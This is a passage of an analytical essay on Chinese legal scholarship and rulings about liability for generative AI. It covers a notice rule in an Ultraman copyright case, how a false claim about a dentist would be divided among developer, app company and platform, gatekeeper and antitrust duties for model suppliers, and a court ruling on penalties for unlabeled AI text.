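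Xu Wei (2024), in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用*, would apply the notice rule directly rather than by analogy to storage sites. Xu accepts chat records and screenshots as ways to locate the infringing content, so SCLA's notice would not fail for lack of a web address. Xu also gives little weight to the absence of an uploader who could send an objection. Once notified, the operator would have to prevent the model from producing the picture again. This duty would last only for a limited time, and its extent would depend on the operator's business model and the state of the technology.

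The Guangzhou court ordered something close to this, except that it acted after a lawsuit and no time limit is reported. The time limit is harder to defend here, because the copyright in Ultraman will outlast any short period and people will keep typing his name. It makes more sense for an obscure drawing that the model is unlikely to reproduce. The award of 10,000 yuan was low, and Xu's 2025 article on damages favors low awards, partly because it treats a provider's fault at the generation stage as negligence.

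Xiong Qi's analogy with storage sites would cover the operator. Even before a notice, SCLA could plausibly argue that the operator should have known of the infringement because Ultraman is famous. After a notice, Xiong's condition for changing the model's parameters seems to be met, because the same simple prompt kept producing the character. But Tab's operator had only an API connection, so it could not change the parameters. It could filter prompts, block pictures or switch suppliers. Xiong would also have providers label the parts of the notified content that involve other people's works, which is of little use if the whole picture is Ultraman.

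The analogy also needs a user who infringed, but the person typing on Tab was acting for the rights holder. Yang Xianbin's approach has the same problem. Yang normally prefers supplementary liability, which covers what a main wrongdoer fails to pay, but the only other possible wrongdoer in the Guangzhou case was the developer, which SCLA had not sued. If the operator should have known about the copying, Yang would allow punitive damages, which could have cost it more than 10,000 yuan. Yang would also bar a provider from recovering its payment where unlawful source material or input led to the infringing content and a user then spread it.

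Wang Chongmin and Gu Jiayuan (2026) propose varying the rule by type of output. Such a rule could treat a near-copy of Ultraman more strictly than a wrong answer about a campus, and the courts have already reached roughly that result without one.

Huang Yuye and Yang Yinan (2024) propose a new safe harbor with separate conditions for training and output in *论生成式人工智能版权侵权“双阶”避风港规则的构建*. During training, a provider could use works without prior permission if it disclosed information about them, respected authors' reservations, earned nothing directly from the works and contributed to collective compensation. Liu's rule would impose none of these conditions under copyright law. For output, the provider would have to handle complaints, remove duplicate works from the data, reduce overfitting (where a model fits its training examples too closely and so tends to repeat them), resist users' attempts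 to extract copies, and filter works on request.

Tab's operator would have failed the first output condition because it had no complaint channel. It could have set one up in a few days and added better filters. Removing duplicates and reducing overfitting would do more to stop the model from copying, but those were tasks for the company that trained it, which was not before the court.

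## Dividing responsibility among developers, application providers and large platforms

Like Tab's operator, many companies that offer generative AI rely on someone else's model. A developer trains a model, a second company builds an application on it, a user asks a question, and a social platform may spread the answer. Chinese scholars disagree about which parties in this sequence, called the AI value chain, should be responsible for harm.

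### How Liu divides duties

Liu has written about dividing duties only in the context of protecting children. In *从限制到调控* (2025), an article on minors' use of AI applications, she assigns each task to the party with the best information and the lowest costs. The government can see which risks are spreading across the industry, but it can't follow individual children. Parents know their own children but often lack the skills or tools to supervise them. The platform has the technology and learns a good deal about a user over weeks of conversation.

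She therefore wants the government to set the rules and warn of new dangers, and platforms to identify minors and adjust the service to them. Parents would get simpler controls but also more responsibility. For example, if a child made large payments without permission, a parent who was careless would bear some of the consequences.

Liu relies heavily on platforms because AI conversations are private and the system generates its answers on the spot. Unlike on a video site, moderators can't review them in time, so protection has to come mainly from design and testing before release. The conversations also help a platform work out that a user is a child, and Liu would let platforms analyze minors' data for that purpose without the usual consent.

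A company could keep few records and then claim it knew too little to have heavy duties. Liu partly addresses this problem by giving platforms a residual responsibility to look for protective measures even when no authority has told them to. But the sanction she attaches is reputational damage, which won't worry every company.

The article treats the company behind an AI application as a single platform, whether or not it built the model. Liu does not appear to have published a view on how developers and application providers should share duties. She also does not seem to have written about how competition law should treat platforms that own models, or about gatekeeper duties for large AI providers, which are extra obligations placed on very large platforms because others depend on them.

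Liu wants stricter safeguards and regular outside evaluation for platforms with a major influence on minors, and she describes AI applications as hubs through which people increasingly reach other services. These two points are the closest the article comes to discussing the position of businesses that depend on a platform, but both concern risks to children.

### A false answer about a dentist

Suppose a company runs an app for finding doctors and buys access to another company's model. A user asks about a dentist, and the app displays a false claim that he lost his license for billing patients for work he never did. The user posts a screenshot on a social platform, where thousands of people read it.

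The developer knows that its model sometimes invents facts about people, but it had no particular reason to think of this dentist. It can train the model to avoid accusing private individuals without a source. It is also the only party that can correct the model for every app that uses it. But it may not have a record of the conversation or hear about the complaint.

The app company knows much more than the developer about how the model is used. People come to its app to ask about named doctors, so it can easily foresee false claims about them. It could use only an official register to answer questions about licenses. Once the dentist complains, it can block the answer within minutes and search its records for other users who received it. But it can't repair the model, and the developer's next version may behave differently from the one the company tested.

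These two companies may also disagree about what caused the error. If the app retrieved a news story about another dentist with the same name and gave it to the model, the app company probably caused the error. If the app supplied nothing, the error more likely came from the model. The dentist can't tell from a screenshot which of these happened, so any workable division of liability would need a rule on who must keep records of what the app gave the model and produce them in court.

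The user could have checked the claim before posting it, and did more than anyone else to spread it. Still, someone who consults an app for finding doctors has some reason to trust what it says about doctors. The social platform usually can't know that the post is false until the dentist sends a notice. It can then remove the post under article 1195 and perhaps alert people who saw it, but neither step stops the app from repeating the claim to the next person who asks.

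In an article on damages, Xu Wei proposes that the provider send a correction to users who saw the false output or publish one on a dedicated page. Xu would not require an apology and would usually rule out damages for emotional distress. Repair is difficult here because the app company's correction might reach one person, while only the social platform can reach the thousands who read the post. Xu also excludes downstream harm from damages, which seems too generous to the app company if it could easily foresee that people would share its answers.

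### Who should answer first

The Interim Measures do not settle the matter because they rely on a single category, the provider. The app company is clearly a provider. A developer that sells API access might be one too, but if it sells only to businesses, it could argue that it doesn't offer a service to the public. Qin Ruibiao (2024), in *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径*, attributes this kind of problem to rules that grew out of an earlier generation of AI and do not yet fit an industry that builds applications on large models and sells models as a service.

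Liu Jinrui (2025), a researcher at the China Law Society, starts from the whole AI value chain in *生成式大模型沿人工智能价值链的风险共治*. Risks from training pass downstream and deployment adds more, so Liu Jinrui proposes that the parties govern them together. This describes the dentist's case well, since either company could have prevented the answer. It is less helpful to the dentist, who needs to know whom to sue, because each company can blame the other if everyone shares the responsibility.

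Several drafts of a national AI law try to be more specific. A group of scholars published one in March 2024 that distinguishes developers, providers and users and adds duties for "critical AI". *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计*, an article on liability under a future AI law, also starts from these three roles and argues that the developer should not be first in line. Part of the reason is that an injured person should be able to get a remedy in one place. For products and services alike, the article would make liability depend on risk:

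| Risk of the AI | Rule | What it would mean for the dentist |
|---|---|---|
| High | Liability without fault | He need not show carelessness |
| Limited | Presumed fault | The defendant must show that it took care |
| Low | Ordinary fault | He must show carelessness |

The dentist in this example would probably sue the app company first. That makes sense, because the company chose to use a general model to answer questions about doctors, and the dentist can identify it from the screenshot. The company could then try to recover any damages it pays from the developer. But a small app company may have had to accept the developer's standard contract, which could exclude such claims. If the app company goes bankrupt, the dentist may get nothing.

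Classifying an app could also be hard. An app that recommends treatments may well be high-risk, but this one only tells people about dentists. The same false sentence from the same model could lead to liability without fault in one app but only with proof of fault in another. This difference is defensible for the app company, which controls how the model is used, but less so for a developer that has thousands of business customers and can't check what each of them is doing.

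Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences instead proposes governing foundation models (general models on which others build applications) through platform rules. The developer would set conditions for the businesses that build on its model and act against those that break them, much as a marketplace supervises its merchants. An earlier draft from the academy, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), also gives developers of foundation models special duties.

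Under this approach, the developer could require the doctor-finding app's provider to take license information from an official register, and suspend the app if the provider refused. That might prevent a lot of harm with little effort. But it would also give a private company considerable power over its customers, some of which may compete with its own apps. It would do little about errors that come from the model, because the developer would supervise its customers but not itself.

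Some companies prefer to divide responsibility by permission. *以良法善治 护航智能向善* (China National Radio, 2026) reports that a business representative at an internet law forum in Wuzhen in November argued that responsibility should follow authorization step by step. The representative was referring to AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user by calling on other services. Tracing permissions is useful if a user authorizes an agent to book a hotel and it books the wrong one. But it would not show who should have protected the dentist, who authorized nothing.

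None of these proposals is law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, but as of early December 2026 China has no comprehensive AI statute. In a 2024 symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues, *人工智能法*, the editors observed that most scholars had come to favor an AI law but still disagreed about its aims, structure and rules. *中国人工智能立法*, an essay in the June 2026 issue of the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, describes China as committed to further research and drafting, and warns against building the law around a list of feared risks. China National Radio described the legislative work as accelerating in November.

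In the meantime, courts and regulators are filling some of the gaps. On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance on AI disputes, which covers topics including personality rights, self-driving cars and copyright. Reputation is a personality right, so judges would presumably consult the guidance in the dentist's case. Zhao Jingwu (2026) writes in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* that a new national plan calls for better assessment and filing of agents, models that run on users' devices, and humanlike companions.

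### Whether a model supplier is a gatekeeper

China already has gatekeeper duties for data. Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies to companies that run important internet platforms with a huge number of users and complex kinds of business. Such a company must:

- set up a compliance system and an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise its handling of personal information;
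- write fair and open rules on how businesses on the platform handle such information;
- stop serving businesses that seriously break the law in handling it;
- publish regular reports on its social responsibility in this field.

Yin Yuhan (2025) explains in *个人信息守门人的角色定位与制度机理* that the article has been hard to put into practice, partly because its terms are abstract. Scholars have treated the gatekeeper as either a quasi-regulator or a quasi-monopolist, and Yin argues that only the first reading is right. If so, a model supplier's market share matters less than its ability to supervise the businesses that use its model.

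A supplier that runs the model on its own servers has some of that ability, because it can cut off a customer's access. But if it publishes the model's weights (the trained parameters), anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere. The supplier then can't see or stop what they do with it.

User counts are also an awkward way to measure a model supplier's scale. Regulations on network data that took effect in January 2025 define a large platform partly as one with at least 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly active users. A supplier without its own app might have only a few thousand business customers, even if a hundred million people use its model through those customers' apps. Counting those people would make sense if the concern is how far an error can spread, but it makes less sense for duties about personal information that the supplier may never receive.

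Competition law uses a different test. The antitrust guidelines that the State Council's Anti-Monopoly Commission issued in February 2021 explain how to apply the Anti-Monopoly Law to platforms. To judge whether a platform is dominant, authorities consider its market share, its finances and technology, the barriers to entry, and how far other businesses depend on it. Being large does not by itself break these rules, but a dominant platform may not refuse to deal, tie products together or treat similar trading partners differently without a valid reason.

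*互联网平台反垄断合规指引*, a separate set of compliance guidelines, defines a platform as a business that lets interdependent groups interact under its rules to create value together. A marketplace with buyers and sellers clearly qualifies. A company that only sells API access looks more like an ordinary supplier, although a store where developers offer AI agents to the public would be a platform. The difference matters little in practice because the Anti-Monopoly Law applies to any dominant company.

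Dependence is harder to judge. A merchant who leaves a large marketplace loses customers and reviews built up over years. An app company can often switch models by connecting to another API and repeating its tests, and its users may not notice. Switching is more expensive if the company has fine-tuned the old model on its own data, or if the supplier also provides its cloud computing.

In *生成式人工智能垄断风险及其合作监管*, Wang Lei (2026) traces the main monopoly risk to large technology companies' control of data and computing power, and warns that they may also restrict access to foundation models. Wang thinks antitrust enforcement alone can't keep up and would combine it with self-regulation by these companies. Self-regulation could help with technical detail, but a company has little reason to disclose that it is shutting out a rival. Chen Bing and Dong Siyan (2025), in *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设*, find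 both low-level competition and structural monopoly in the market for general models. They favor preventive rules but want regulators to proceed cautiously.

The company with the model does not always control access to the apps its assistant uses. In December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE had to withdraw features of an AI assistant that operated other companies' apps on a user's phone, after those apps' security controls blocked it. Singapore Management University reports that its computer scientist Pradeep Reddy Varakantham was surprised that ZTE had given the assistant system-level permissions without the app developers' consent. He also expects agents to threaten apps' advertising income, because people will spend less time in the apps.

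In this dispute the established apps looked more like gatekeepers than ByteDance did. Their operators' reasons may have been partly sound, since an agent that can operate a payment app is a real security risk. A competition authority would first have to decide whether any of the apps was dominant, and then separate that risk from the operators' wish to protect advertising.

The case for gatekeeper duties is fairly weak for a company that only supplies a model customers can replace, but much stronger for one that owns a leading model, the cloud it runs on and the platform through which people reach apps. Such a company can raise a rival's costs at several points, and a developer whose app depends on it for one service may find it hard to stop using the others.

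### Explaining a penalty for unlabeled AI text

A large platform's power over its users raises a related problem in the labeling of AI-generated content. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required providers to label this content and platforms to check for the label. If a platform finds no label but detects signs of AI, it is supposed to mark the content as suspected AI. Some platforms also punish users who fail to declare AI-generated content.

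China National Radio's report *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释”*, from November 11, 2026, describes the case of a user named Tang, who posted text that he said was his own. An algorithm classified it as unlabeled AI content, and the platform hid it and barred him from posting. His appeal failed, and he sued in the Beijing Internet Court. The platform argued that its detection method was a technical secret and that it did not have to explain the finding.

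The court accepted that the platform could check for AI text under its own rules, but held that any penalty needed a reasonable basis. Tang had written the text on the spot, so it was unrealistic to expect him to produce drafts, while the platform controlled the algorithm and its results. Because the platform had not given an adequate explanation, the court found that the penalty lacked a factual basis and ordered the platform to stop hiding the text and delete the violation from its records.

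The court has applied the same reasoning to an online marketplace that charged a merchant a penalty based on its own model's quality ranking and couldn't explain how the model's reasoning led to the penalty. Disputes over platforms' penalties have become common. The court received 311 such cases in 2024, 2,970 in 2025 and 6,909 in the first ten months of 2026, although these cover all kinds of penalties and most of them probably have nothing to do with AI.

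The ruling requires a reasonable explanation but does not require the algorithm to be published. It will be difficult to decide how much detail is enough. An author told that a detector gave his text a 92 percent chance of being AI-generated would learn very little and have almost nothing to dispute. A label or other record from the company that generated the text would be better evidence, but it is often lost when someone copies the words or takes a screenshot. If a platform has only a detector's score, marking the post as suspected AI seems safer than hiding it and silencing the author, because a mistaken label does less harm and is easier to undo.
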